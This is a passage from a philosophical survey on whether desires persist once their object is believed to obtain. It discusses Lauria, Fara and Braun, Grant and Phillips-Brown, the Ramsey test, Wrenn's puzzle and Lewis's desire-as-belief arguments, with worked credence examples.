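Under another rule, based on belief revision, John wants *p* if, once he revises his beliefs to include *p*, every world he considers possible is among his favourites. Van Rooy assumes that someone who wants *p* doesn't yet believe it, and the rule does badly without this assumption. If a mother already believes that her daughter is well, revising her beliefs to include this changes nothing, so she would count as wanting her daughter to be well only if she were perfectly happy with everything else. The rule would also treat all her beliefs alike. If she believed that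 her neighbour owned a blue car, she would count as wanting him to own one whenever she counted as wanting her daughter to be well.

The rule based on Jeffrey's theory excludes wanting what one is certain of because of how it measures desirability. The others exclude wanting what one believes, either because the linguist added a condition against it or because the rule has nothing to compare *p* with. None of this is independent evidence that desires end when people come to believe they are satisfied. Whether the rules should allow desires that people believe are satisfied depends on how we interpret sentences like the one about Lisbon.

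### A fish that isn't the right fish

So far we have assumed that the words after "want" specify what the desire is for. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara gave an example in which they don't. Fiona says she wants to catch a fish. She wants one big enough to eat, but she catches a tiny minnow. She knows she has caught a fish, but she hasn't got what she wanted.

Fara's example challenges what Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, call the *Satisfaction-is-Truth Principle*. According to this principle, if someone wants *p*, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where *p* is true. Most philosophers take this for granted. Fara and William Lycan reject it because they think Fiona wants to catch a fish, even though catching just any fish won't satisfy her desire.

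David Braun defends the principle in two ways. One is to deny that Fiona, strictly speaking, wants to catch a fish. A teacher who says she wants everyone to arrive on time for the next seminar doesn't mean everyone in the universe. On Braun's view, she says something false, but she also asserts something true about her students, so we accept her remark. Perhaps Fiona likewise says something false while asserting that she wants to catch a fish large enough for a meal.

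Grant and Phillips-Brown test this suggestion by asking whether the speaker would have to take her words back. They imagine Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone objects, she has to admit that she doesn't. Yannick also says he lives in Paris, but he lives in the Marais, a district of the city, and has nothing to take back if someone points this out. Their own version of Fiona is Millie, who is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the fridge is spoiled. If someone objects that she wants *fresh* milk, she can agree without giving up her claim to want milk, so she resembles Yannick rather than Brigitte. The teacher, if pressed, would have to admit that she doesn't want literally everyone to come on time.

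Braun's other defence is that Fiona's desire to catch a fish is satisfied, though Fiona is not. She has a second desire, to catch a fish big enough to eat, which the minnow doesn't satisfy. On Farokhi Kakesh's reconstruction of his reasoning in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (2023), someone in Fiona's position realises that she can't catch a large fish without catching a fish, and so adopts catching a fish as a goal.

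People probably don't acquire goals in this way. Fiona can't catch a large fish without moving some water, but she needn't want to move water. And catching a fish, such as a minnow, doesn't bring her closer to catching a large one in the way that buying a rod does.

Grant and Phillips-Brown also argue that Millie doesn't have the general desire that Braun's defence requires. The argument relies on the idea that people are disposed to satisfy their desires:

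1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk.
2. She believes that drinking the spoiled milk would result in this, but she isn't disposed to drink it.
3. So she has no such desire.
4. But she does want to drink milk.
5. So someone can want *p* without having a desire that is satisfied whenever *p* is true.

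One could object to the second step that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but that her desire not to be sick is stronger. Portia is similar: she longs for a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. To avoid this objection, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants a tree planted by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get are bonsais. If someone offers to plant a bonsai for her, at no cost or trouble, she doesn't care either way. No competing desire holds her back, so it is hard to believe that she has a desire that any tree at all would satisfy.

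This is more convincing than an appeal to what we would say about Fiona and her minnow, because it relies on what Trina would do. Grant and Phillips-Brown don't claim to know exactly where the link between report and desire fails. One possibility they favour is that someone wants *p* by desiring something more specific that entails *p*, such as a tree tall enough to hide the statue. They add that this can't hold for everything a desire entails, since a dying man may want to die quickly without wanting to die.

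Farokhi Kakesh tries to defend the principle by distinguishing two readings of a report. If Jamie says that he wants a Persian rug, he may mean that any Persian rug will do, or he may have a particular rug or type of rug in mind. Jamie wants one for his living room, so his mother's gift of a Persian rug to hang on the wall doesn't satisfy him. On Farokhi Kakesh's view, the gift also doesn't make it true that he has a Persian rug in the sense he intended, so this isn't a case where what he wanted is true but his desire is unsatisfied. By the same reasoning, Millie doesn't believe that drinking the spoiled milk would make true what she said she wanted.

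This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful. Millie herself calls the stuff in the fridge milk, and Jamie would have to admit that he now owns a Persian rug. If the principle is about what they had in mind rather than what their words mean, it may well be true, but we can no longer use it to infer a person's desire from her report.

### What the minnow changes

All these philosophers can agree that after catching the minnow, Fiona still wants something she believes she doesn't have. Grant and Phillips-Brown would say this remaining desire is her original one, which was always for a fish of a decent size. For Braun, it is a second desire that she had alongside the one for a fish. Either way, she believes she has what she said she wanted without believing she has everything she wanted.

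Someone who believes *p* and truly says that she wants *p* isn't necessarily a counterexample to Lauria's principle, because the principle has to concern what the desire is really for. Fiona has caught a fish and can still truly say that she wants to catch a fish, but nobody would think that this refutes Lauria. His defenders can say that her report left out part of the desire she already had, which is a better reply than claiming that she has acquired a new, successor desire.

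As with successor desires, the danger is that a defender could claim that any awkward report leaves something out. We can check this claim by asking what the person would have done before she got what she said she wanted. Fiona wouldn't have bothered to fish for minnows, which shows that her desire was for something more specific than a fish.

We can apply the same test to the mother who wants her daughter to be well this afternoon. Suppose the girl was ill this morning, and the only medicine available would keep her well until evening and no longer. Her mother would have given it to her at once. So there is no sign that she wanted only the kind of afternoon that leads to a healthy week, in the way Trina wanted only the kind of tree that hides a statue. This isn't proof, because Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle runs from desires to dispositions, not the reverse. But if the defender says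 the mother's desire for a healthy afternoon was really for something else, he needs evidence, and her behaviour provides none.

The woman in Lisbon is harder to classify. If her job were about to move her to Madrid, she might say that living in Lisbon until Friday was no use to her. In that case, she wanted a life in Lisbon, and she doesn't yet believe that she has had it. Or she might treasure every remaining day. Two people could give the same report and differ in this way, and only the one who treasured her remaining days would be a problem for Lauria.

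### How reports mislead

Even if we know what a desire is for, people's reports may be poor evidence of whether they have it. Gregory, in *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, gives two reasons. One is that "I don't want *p*" is ambiguous. If you don't want someone's office repainted, you probably have no desire about it either way. If you don't want to visit the dentist, you want *not* to go, though you may also want to go for the sake of your teeth.

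The other reason is that people usually say only what is worth saying. Everyone has many weak desires, so mentioning one suggests that it is strong or otherwise notable. People may also not mention a desire because it is obvious, or may even deny having it. An employee who wants to go to work to pay the rent may say that he doesn't want to go, meaning that he doesn't enjoy it.

Gregory uses these points to defend the theory that people act only on desires, but the points also weaken the evidence on both sides of the present dispute. The mother finds it bizarre to be told that she no longer wants her daughter to be healthy, perhaps because it sounds like an accusation that she wants her daughter to be ill. A defender of Lauria's principle can therefore say that the denial that she has this desire is true but easy to misunderstand. On the other hand, people rarely say that they want what they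 obviously have, and it sounds strange when they do. This may be because the listener could have taken the desire for granted, in which case the strangeness is no evidence that the desire is missing.

If the second explanation is right, and such reports sound strange only because they are uninformative, they should sound normal when someone needs the information. They often do. A friend who suspects that the woman in Lisbon is there only for her husband's sake might ask whether she wants to live there, and she can answer that she does. People also say "I have the job I want", which would be peculiar if nobody could want a job they knew they had.

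The prediction fails for finished events. Suppose a friend watched the coin land heads but doesn't know which side the gambler bet on. He needs to know the gambler's attitude, yet he will ask "Did you want heads?" and not "Do you want it to have come up heads?" So the present-tense "want" seems not to fit finished events, for some reason other than a lack of information. English speakers either use the past tense or switch to "glad".

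That pattern could reflect a change in the gambler's mind, or only a convention about which word to use. Van Rooy similarly suggests that "hope" and "intend" might have the same truth conditions and differ only in when it is appropriate to use them. Heim's rule also separates John's beliefs from his preferences. When he becomes certain that he will go to the films, he has fewer belief worlds, but his ranking of worlds can stay the same. If "want" then stops applying to him, the change in his beliefs and a rule about the word are enough to explain why. A language could have a single verb that covered both wanting and being glad. A gambler who spoke it could use that verb before and after the toss, and his state of mind might be the same as an English-speaking gambler's.

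## Supposing that a desire is satisfied: the Ramsey test and conditional desire

While the coin is still in the air, the gambler could suppose that it lands heads and ask himself whether, on that supposition, he wants heads. Philosophers use a procedure like this for beliefs and call it the *Ramsey test*, after Frank Ramsey, who described it in a footnote in 1929.

Ramsey imagined two people arguing about whether *q* will happen if *p* does, when both are in doubt about *p*. They are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", he wrote, and arguing about *q* on that basis. He added that for someone certain that *p* is false, the question can only be about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. According to Günther and Sisti (2022), in *Ramsey’s conditionals*, Robert Stalnaker overlooked this remark when he extended the test in 1968 to people who already believe *p* or its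 opposite. His version has three steps:

1. Add *p* hypothetically to your beliefs.
2. Change your other beliefs as needed to keep everything consistent, without giving up *p*.
3. See whether *q* is then true.

Peter Gärdenfors restated the test in the AGM framework, so that a person accepts "if *p*, *q*" exactly when *q* is among her beliefs after revising them to include *p*. He later proved that the test conflicts with other plausible conditions on belief revision. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, explain his version as the question of what would be the case if one *learned* that *p*.

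The Ramsey test extends easily to desire. To find out whether he wants his umbrella tomorrow if it rains, Sam supposes that it will rain, drops the picnic from his plans, and sees whether he wants the umbrella. The test can also be applied when the condition and the object of the desire are the same proposition, *p*. A mother waiting for her daughter's test results can suppose that her daughter is well and see whether, under that supposition, she wants her daughter to be well.

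"If *p*, then *p*" always passes the test for belief, because revising one's beliefs to include *p* puts *p* among them. But a person who supposes *p* need not want it. If the mother has to imagine *believing* that her daughter is well and say what she would then want, the answer depends on which theory of desire one already holds. Lauria would say that she would be glad and no longer want it, and Oddie that she would want it as before. If she only has to picture her daughter well and say whether she is in favour of that, she is. But she is still in doubt about whether her daughter is well, and nobody denies that people want things they are in doubt about. Richard Bradley's two measures of conditional desirability differ in the same way, with the value of *p* given *p* being zero on one and unchanged on the other.

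Waiting until the results arrive doesn't help. Once the mother believes that her daughter is well, applying the Ramsey test just means checking whether she wants what she now believes she has, so the test can't settle the dispute. It does show that we need to distinguish supposing something from believing it. Supposing that a desire is satisfied doesn't end it, since someone can daydream about seeing Niagara and still want to see it.

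### The surprise party

A man has a business partner who is a very good liar. He accepts that if she is deceiving him, he doesn't believe it. Sentences like this are called Thomason conditionals, after the logician Richmond Thomason. They are a problem for the view that to suppose something is to imagine having learned it, because if the man learned that his partner was deceiving him, he would believe it. Willer (2010), in *New surprises for the Ramsey test*, uses such sentences to argue that to suppose something is not to adopt a potential state of full belief.

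The same difference matters for desires. Nadia turns forty on Saturday and wants her friends to be planning a surprise party. On Wednesday she supposes that they are, and is delighted to imagine her friend Omar phoning a caterer while she suspects nothing. On Thursday she finds an order in Omar's coat for a cake with her name on it. Now she believes that there will be a party, so it can't surprise her.

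If on Wednesday she had supposed that she would *learn* about the party before Saturday, she would have foreseen her disappointment. To predict how learning something will affect her, she has to suppose that she has learned it. If she supposes only that it is true, she imagines a situation in which she doesn't know about it, which is what she wants.

Let *p* be the proposition that her friends are planning a party for Saturday. Like Fiona's remark about the fish, "Nadia wants *p*" leaves out part of what she wants, which is closer to "*p*, and I do not believe *p*". This can easily be true. On Wednesday it was, so her desire was satisfied. But she could not coherently have believed so at the time:

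1. Suppose that Nadia believes "*p*, and I do not believe *p*".
2. Then she believes *p*.
3. So the second half of what she believes is false.
4. If she also knows what she believes, she believes that she believes *p*, which contradicts that second half.

The first three steps already show that she can't *know* that the desire is satisfied, since nobody knows something false. Other desires are like this. Wrenn observes in *A Puzzle About Desire* that someone who wants to believe a proposition although it is false could never know that this desire is fulfilled.

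Nadia wanted her friends to be planning a party, and the prospect lost its charm when she learned that they were. Her discovery *frustrated* her desire by making half of its object false, though from outside her case looks like good evidence for the death of desire principle. If a pill could erase the memory of the last hour, Nadia would be tempted to take it, whereas Sam, standing at the railing, would not want to forget that he was looking at Niagara Falls.

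Adding "and I do not yet believe it" to the object of a desire does not explain every case in which a desire seems to end. If the mother wanted her daughter to be well without believing it herself, good test results would disappoint her. Nadia's desire is special because she wants not to know.

Her inability to believe the desire satisfied is also temporary. If she had never looked in the coat, she could say on Sunday that her friends were planning a party on Wednesday and that she didn't believe then that they were. So Lauria's principle doesn't apply to her desire while the surprise lasts, because she can't coherently believe it satisfied. By Sunday the desire is about a finished event, and the two sides would disagree about it as they did about the gambler's coin.

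### If supposing were believing

Chalmers and Hájek, in *Ramsey + Moore = God*, show what goes wrong if we ignore the difference between supposing and believing. They consider an *epistemic* reading of the Ramsey test, on which "if *p*, *q*" is acceptable to someone if and only if she would accept *q* if she accepted *p* and considered *q*.

Suppose someone accepts *p* and applies the Ramsey test to the conditional "if *p*, then I believe *p*" by considering whether she believes *p*. If she denies that she does, she is like the speaker in Moore's puzzle about the rain. For similar reasons, it is irrational for her to have no view on the question. So if she is rational, she accepts that she believes *p*, and by the Ramsey test she should accept the conditional. This works for every *p*, so she should think that she believes every truth and is therefore omniscient. By the same reasoning, she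 should accept "if I believe *p*, then *p*" for every *p*, and so think she is infallible. The paper's title refers to these two conclusions.

Chalmers and Hájek note that another version of the test avoids this problem. Ramsey adds in his footnote that the two people are fixing their degrees of belief in *q* given *p*, which suggests that a conditional is acceptable when that degree is high. Suppose the man with the business partner has a credence of 0.1 that she is deceiving him, and a credence of 0.09 that she is deceiving him and he doesn't believe it. His credence that he doesn't believe it, given that she is deceiving him, is 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9, so he can accept the Thomason conditional without thinking that he is omniscient.

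Williams (2012), in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*, agrees that the epistemic reading is faulty, but he attributes the fault to a supposition about conscious belief that people have to make when they apply the test, not to Moore-paradoxical beliefs. If he is right, that is another reason to distinguish supposing *p* from supposing that one believes *p*, which is the only distinction required here.

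A similar argument seems to threaten Lauria's principle. According to the principle, if the mother came to accept that her daughter was well, she would no longer want her to be well, and if she knew her own mind, she would accept that she didn't. So on the epistemic reading, she should already accept "if my daughter is well, I do not want her to be well". By the same reasoning, everyone should think that nothing they want is the case, which is absurd.

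The problem is the epistemic reading, though, not the principle. Lauria never claimed that a desire ends when its object becomes true. While she waits for the results, the mother is sure that she wants her daughter to be well, so her credence that she wants this, given that her daughter is well, is close to 1. On the credence version of the test, she therefore rejects the absurd conditional, and she can do so even if her desire will end when the results arrive.

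### Wanting what one does not want

In *A Moorean paradox of desire*, David Wall (2012) considers desires that are partly about what one desires, rather than about what one believes, as Nadia's is. His examples are a person who wants to have a particular desire that is frustrated, and a person who wants something to be the case about which she is indifferent. He argues that both desires would be irrational for reasons much like those that make the beliefs in Moore's paradox irrational.

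In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's edited collection, Wall begins with belief. Someone who thinks "it is raining and I believe it is not raining" ascribes to herself a belief that she takes to be false. But anyone who can use the concept of belief should recognise that a false belief has gone wrong. He takes this to show that there is a norm against having false beliefs, and he thinks there is a similar norm against frustrated desires.

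The philosopher Patricia Marino argued that it is not necessarily bad for a desire to be frustrated. For example, it is better if a supporter of apartheid doesn't get what he wants, and an addict who hates her craving may prefer that it stay frustrated. Wall replies that Marino is judging what these people want, whereas his norm is about how they should regulate their desires, whatever those desires are for.

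Wall's norm fits badly with Lauria's principle. If a desire violates the norm when it is frustrated, it presumably meets the norm when it is satisfied. But according to Lauria, nobody still has a desire that she believes to be satisfied. So nobody could recognise that one of her present desires met the norm, though people often recognise that their beliefs are true. This odd result doesn't follow if desires can survive the belief that they are satisfied, because the mother can then still want something that she sees is the case.

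There are good reasons to doubt the norm, however. Nobody would find fault with a mother for wanting her sick daughter to be well, unless she should be doing something about it. The working paper *Kinky desires: Why there is no Moore's Paradox of Desire* (2008) discusses wanting *p* while also wanting not to desire *p*. In *Moore's paradox in belief and desire*, Williams (2014) argues against Wall that some such desires are rational, and concludes that we should reject certain norms of rational desire.

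A novelist can reasonably want the critics to praise her next book and also want not to want their praise. If wanting both things involves wanting each of them, she wants the praise now, so her wish to be free of that desire is not yet satisfied. But she can coherently want to be free of it by the spring, when the reviews come out. If both wishes come true, she will have the praise and no longer want it, as she had hoped. Losing a desire can therefore be part of getting what one wanted, but only when one wanted to lose it.

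### Cancelled desires

Someone might want an ice cream this afternoon if she still feels like one. If by then she doesn't, and has none, it seems wrong to say that her desire was frustrated. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (no relation, in this debate, to Richard Bradley's measures) have a theory of such cases. As *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) summarises it, a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. For the ice cream, there are three possible results:

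- She still feels like an ice cream and has one, so her desire is *satisfied*.
- She still feels like one and doesn't have one, so it is *frustrated*.
- She no longer feels like one, so it is *cancelled*.

Another example is a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Since there is no Santa, the desire seems neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley apply their theory to every desire by treating unconditional desires as having a trivial condition that is always met.

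Farokhi Kakesh thinks we can do without cancellation. Derek wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to then. When the moon rises, he no longer wants to swim, and he stays on the shore. On her view, his earlier desire is frustrated because he didn't swim, but Derek himself isn't frustrated. Like Braun, she separates the satisfaction of a desire from the feelings of the person who had it. A blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake and wrongly believes he is eating it may feel satisfied even though his desire isn't.

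The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully explain Derek's case. People usually see the frustration of their desires as some reason for regret, even if they feel nothing at the time. Derek would think it silly to regret staying out of cold water when he no longer wanted to swim. McDaniel and Bradley can explain this, since he wanted to swim only on a condition that he didn't meet.

Desires seem to stop when people come to believe they are satisfied. Perhaps this is because everyone wants things only on the condition that they are still unsettled. Suppose that Sam wants to see Niagara Falls on the condition that he doesn't believe he is seeing them. When he recognises the Falls, the condition fails and his desire is cancelled, like the desire for ice cream in someone who has lost her appetite. But Sam *got* what he wanted. If his desire had this condition, he could satisfy it only by seeing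 the Falls without realising it.

The mistake is to treat a claim about when people have a desire as a claim about what would satisfy it. Lauria's principle is about when people have desires. So is a stronger claim that *The Object of a Desire* derives from its view, that we can't desire what we think will, without a doubt, be the case. Neither claim implies that Sam's desire was cancelled, since a defender of either can say that the desire was satisfied and then ended.

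A few desires probably do depend on doubt in the way McDaniel and Bradley's theory allows. A woman watching two strangers play tennis picks one to support because that makes the match more fun. She wants her player to win while the result is open. Once she thinks she knows the result, she no longer cares who won, and she isn't bothered if someone tells her that she misread the score. Moe, by contrast, still cared about winning the gold medal when he thought the matter was settled, so he was crushed to learn that he hadn't won it.

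### Wrenn's puzzle

The umbrella and the ice cream involve wanting something *if* a condition holds. But people can also want a conditional to be true, as when a father wants his son to phone if the train is late. If the father then learns that the train is late, it seems he should want his son to phone. Wrenn makes this one of four principles about an ideally rational agent:

1. *Awareness.* If she believes *p*, she knows that she believes it.
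2. *Epistemic Responsibility.* For any *p* she considers, she desires that she believe *p* only if *p* is true.
3. *Conative Consequence.* If she desires that *q* be true if *p* is, and knows that *p* is true, she desires *q*.
4. *Consistency.* She doesn't desire both *p* and not-*p*.

Wrenn uses "desire" to mean wanting something wholeheartedly, all things considered, not just feeling some attraction to it. His example is Sarah, an ideally rational supporter of the New York Yankees, who believes they are losing. She knows she believes this (Awareness), and she wants to believe it only if it is true (Epistemic Responsibility). So she wants the Yankees to be losing (Conative Consequence). If she also wants them not to be losing, as any supporter would, she violates Consistency. It seems to follow that a rational person never wants things to be different from how she thinks they are.

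Wrenn's puzzle is how to avoid that conclusion. The first three principles are enough for the present question. They lead from believing *p* to wanting *p*, whatever *p* is, while the death of desire principle leads from believing *p* to *not* wanting *p*. If all four principles were true, an ideally rational agent could never believe anything she had considered.

A defender of the death of desire principle should reject Epistemic Responsibility. Sarah believes that the Yankees are losing. Since "I believe they are losing only if they are" follows from the claim that they are losing, she should believe that she is not mistaken. She therefore believes that her desire not to be mistaken is satisfied, and on the defender's view that desire has ended. The defender can keep the other principles. If the father learns that the train is late and doesn't yet believe that his son will phone, the defender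 can agree that the father wants his son to phone.

One difficulty for this view is that a careful person doesn't seem to stop caring whether she is right about something once she makes up her mind. The defender can reply that she still wants to avoid future mistakes and is ready to reconsider, which resembles what he said about wanting to stay healthy. That is plausible for the many beliefs she might later have to revise, but less so for a belief about a finished event that she will never need to think about again.

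People who think that desires survive also have to reject a premise. They hold only that people *can* want what they believe is the case, and Sarah plainly doesn't want her team to lose. The best premise for them to reject is again Epistemic Responsibility, but for another reason. People who believe bad news often say "I hope I'm wrong". Suppose a Yankees win is worth 10 to Sarah and being right about the score is worth 1. She believes they are losing, so being right would be worth 1 and being wrong would be worth 10, and all things considered she would rather be wrong.

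Wrenn answers a related objection from Christian Piller, who independently discovered a version of the puzzle. If I believe I'll have a mild headache next Wednesday, either I will have the headache or my belief is false, and both are bad. So I have *some* reason to want the headache, even if I would prefer to be mistaken. This may be true, but Epistemic Responsibility is about what a person wants after weighing everything, and someone can have some reason to want a headache without wanting it wholeheartedly.

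Piller would replace the desire to believe only what is true with a desire to believe things if they are true and a desire not to believe contradictory pairs. Wrenn objects that error would then be bad only because it involves ignorance or contradiction, whereas making a losing bet is worse than making no bet. The objection has some force, but the survival view doesn't need Piller's replacement. Sarah can have a strong general desire to avoid error and a stronger desire for the Yankees to win.

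She could instead reject Conative Consequence. In one of Wrenn's examples, someone wants you to commit any murders gently and knows that you are committing some, but wants you to commit none. Wrenn has a reply to another apparent counterexample, about bankruptcy. Suppose I want you to file for bankruptcy only if you can't pay your bills, and then I learn that you have filed. I needn't start wanting you to be unable to pay. I can give up the conditional desire, since the principle forbids only keeping it while knowing that you have filed and not wanting you to be unable to pay. This reply makes the principle harder to refute with examples, so rejecting Epistemic Responsibility looks easier.

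When the news is good, the survival view is consistent with everything the mother says about herself. She believes that her daughter is well, badly wants not to be wrong about that, and so wants her daughter to be well. Her account won't convince the defender, though, because he has already denied that she can want not to be wrong about a question she has settled.

### What things would be like otherwise

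Wrenn thinks the most promising solution is a *contrastive* view of desire. On this view, someone wants *p* if she prefers the way things would be if *p* were true to the way they would be if *p* were false. Only some possibilities are relevant to the comparison, and context determines which. For example, if Bill wants the Black Forest torte on a dessert menu and Amanda then mentions the excellent cheesecake next door, he may no longer want the torte.

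A pair of sentences that Lindström and Rabinowicz discuss shows why the words "would be" matter. A member of the Warren Commission believes that Oswald shot President Kennedy. If he learned that Oswald hadn't, he would conclude that somebody else had. But he also thinks that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody would have. He surely wishes that Oswald hadn't done it. If he applied the Ramsey test by revising his beliefs, he would still believe that Kennedy had been killed, and his wish would make no sense. To understand the wish, we have to ask how things would have gone if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, rather than what the member would conclude on learning that he hadn't.

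Wrenn gives a similar reason for changing the standard formulas of decision theory. He measures the desire for *p* by the difference between the desirability of *p* and that of not-*p*, which is undefined for anyone certain of *p*, as in Sam's raffle. So a man who is certain he is in agony has no degree of desire not to be in agony. This is a serious fault in the formula, since he may want that more than anything else. Wrenn supplies the missing values by using conditional credences of a kind Stalnaker proposed, which are defined even when the condition has zero credence.

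The contrastive view also solves Sarah's problem. She wants to avoid error in contexts where the score is fixed and only her beliefs can vary, and she wants the Yankees to win in contexts where the score can vary. These contexts differ, so her desires don't conflict.

If the view is right, the mother can want her daughter to be well while certain that she is, provided that illness is a relevant possibility, as it usually is when parents talk about health. At the railing, nobody is considering any possibility in which Sam isn't seeing Niagara Falls. There is nothing to compare with what he has, so it isn't true that he wants to see them. If Mary says that they nearly spent the day in Toronto, there is again an alternative to compare, and Sam can naturally say that he is where he wants to be.

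This explains the difference between Sam and the mother well, without saying that belief ends desires. But Wrenn admits that the view is undeveloped. He doesn't say whether the relevant possibilities are those that matter to the person with the desire or to whoever is describing the desire. If they are those that matter to the describer, two people talking about Sam on the phone could change whether it is true that he wants to see the Falls just by mentioning Toronto, even if Sam is standing at the railing, unaware of their conversation.

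## If desires were beliefs about what is good

The contrastive view's last problem would not arise if desires were beliefs about value, because a phone call about Toronto can't change what Sam believes at the railing. According to the *desire-as-belief thesis*, a person wants *p* exactly when she believes that *p* is, or would be, good. In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer distinguishes this from the version Gregory defends, on which wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it.

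As Lauria stressed in arguing against evaluative theories, things don't stop being good when they happen. So if desires were beliefs about what is good, the mother waiting for test results would go on wanting her daughter to be well after getting good news.

Cross (2008), in *Nonbelief and the desire-as-belief thesis*, argues that the thesis is incompatible with the claim that nobody wants what she believes to be true. The argument needs only one possible agent, who wants *p* and then expands her beliefs to include it. With the mother as that agent, a natural reconstruction is:

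1. The mother has no settled view about whether her daughter is well, and wants her to be.
2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, she believes that it would be good for her daughter to be well.
3. She learns that her daughter is well. Expansion adds this belief and removes nothing, so she still believes that her daughter's being well is good.
4. By the thesis again, she still wants her daughter to be well.
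5. But she now believes that her daughter is well, so she can't want it.

Cross takes the result as a new reason to reject the desire-as-belief thesis. It is an equally good reason to deny that a desire ends once the agent believes its object is satisfied, and Oddie would use it that way.

The reconstruction assumes both that wanting *p* requires believing *p* good and that believing *p* good is enough for wanting it. Someone could accept only the first claim and add that wanting *p* also requires not believing *p*. The mother would then keep her belief about value and lose her desire, without contradiction. But Lauria's complaint about evaluative theories would then apply, because the added requirement only restates the death of desire principle.

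The argument also applies only to agents who start with no view about *p*. Sam had to give up some beliefs when he reached the Falls, but he should give up only those that conflict with what he now believes, and his belief that seeing the Falls is good does not. A belief that he has a reason to keep driving does conflict with it, so Gregory's version can explain why some desires to act end when the act is done. It is less helpful in the mother's case, because she can want her daughter to be well when there is nothing for her to do.

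In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) argues against Gregory that we can better explain how desires respond to evidence if they are appearances of value. If desires are appearances of value, as Oddie also thinks, the rules for adding beliefs don't govern them, and Cross's argument doesn't apply.

### Lewis's argument

David Lewis attacked the thesis without assuming that desires end. His *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, defends the view, which he calls Humean, that only desires move people to act, while beliefs tell them how to get what they want. An opponent might say that believing that something is good is enough to make a person want it.

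Lewis stated the opponent's thesis in terms of degrees. Write *A*° for the proposition that *A* is good, and let desirabilities run from 0 to 1. Then for every rational agent and every *A*,

V(*A*) = P(*A*°).

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets out the simpler argument that Lewis gave in 1996. It adds Invariance, the assumption that learning *A* leaves the desirability of *A* unchanged:

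1. Before the agent learns *A*, its desirability is P(*A*°).
2. The thesis still holds after she learns *A*, so its desirability is then her new credence in *A*°, which by conditionalisation is P(*A*° | *A*).
3. By Invariance, these two desirabilities are equal.
4. So P(*A*° | *A*) = P(*A*°).

This means that *A* and *A*° must be probabilistically independent, so learning that something has happened gives the agent no evidence about whether it is good. Lewis showed that even if they start out independent, ordinary learning can make them dependent.

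Suppose Sam comes home after a year away. He has a credence of 0.5 that the council has closed the high street to cars, and a credence of 0.5 that closing it would be good. He treats the two as independent, so each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. Then Mary, whose judgement he trusts, tells him that if the council hasn't closed the street, closing it would be good. He rules out the case in which the street is open and closing it wouldn't be good, and divides his credence equally among the other three.

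| | At first | "If it's open, closing it would be good" | "If it's closed, that was a mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, and closing it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Closed, and closing it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closing it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closing it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Credence that closing it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The same credence, given that it is closed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

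Mary has in effect told Sam "*A*, or *A* is good". His credence that the street is closed and his credence that closing it is good both rise to 2/3, but his credence that closing it is good *given* that it is closed stays at 1/2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, he now wants the street closed to degree 2/3. If he then sees from bollards across the road that it is closed, his desire falls to 1/2, which violates Invariance.

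The last column shows what happens if Mary instead says that the council made a mistake if it has closed the street. Bradley and List (2009) use a case with this structure in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. According to the thesis, Sam's desire for the street to be closed has degree 1/3 until he learns that it is closed, and then drops to 0.

An agent can avoid such cases only if she has no relevant doubts. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) state a similar result in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

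Collins (1988), in *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, dealt with full belief instead of credence. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, he showed that a qualitative form of the thesis conflicts with plausible constraints on belief revision. A simple example shows how a conflict can arise. Suppose Sam has no view on whether the council has closed a street or whether closing it would be good. Mary tells him that if the council has closed it, it did the right thing. He still has no view on whether closing it would be good, so by the thesis he doesn't yet want it closed. When he sees bollards blocking the street, he concludes that closing it was good, and so begins to want it closed because he has learned that it is. The death of desire principle predicts the reverse, so the conflict arises even when the agent didn't want *p* beforehand.

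### Repairing the thesis

Bradley and List argue that Lewis's argument works only where Invariance is implausible. Their framework separates ordinary facts from facts about value, and an agent can treat the two as independent, so that learning ordinary facts never changes her opinions about value. If a mother who treats them this way is 90 per cent sure that it is good for her daughter to be well, she will still be 90 per cent sure after learning that her daughter is well. The thesis and Invariance then both hold, and she wants her daughter to be well as much as before.

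Mary's remarks are about facts and values together, so they create a correlation between the two. Bradley and List therefore find it unsurprising that learning whether the street is closed changes Sam's opinion of closing it. This seems right about his opinion, but it is less clear that it is right about his *desire*. After Mary has told him that closing the street was a mistake if it has happened, Sam already thinks that closing it was no good in every case in which it is closed. News that it is closed could only be bad, yet under the thesis his desire for it to be closed has degree 1/3.

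As Campbell reports, the philosopher Huw Price proposed a version that avoids this. It measures Sam's desire by the bottom row of the table, his credence that closing the street is good given that it is closed:

V(*A*) = P(*A*° | *A*).

Learning *A* never changes a probability given *A*, so this version always satisfies Invariance, and Lewis's argument doesn't apply to it. Lewis replied that this version means people want *A* to the degree that they think something objectively good will happen if *A* is true. He thought this was the wrong form of the view he was attacking, but he didn't try to refute it. Which form he had in mind hardly matters to whether desire lasts. On Price's version, Sam wants the street closed exactly as much after seeing the bollards as before.

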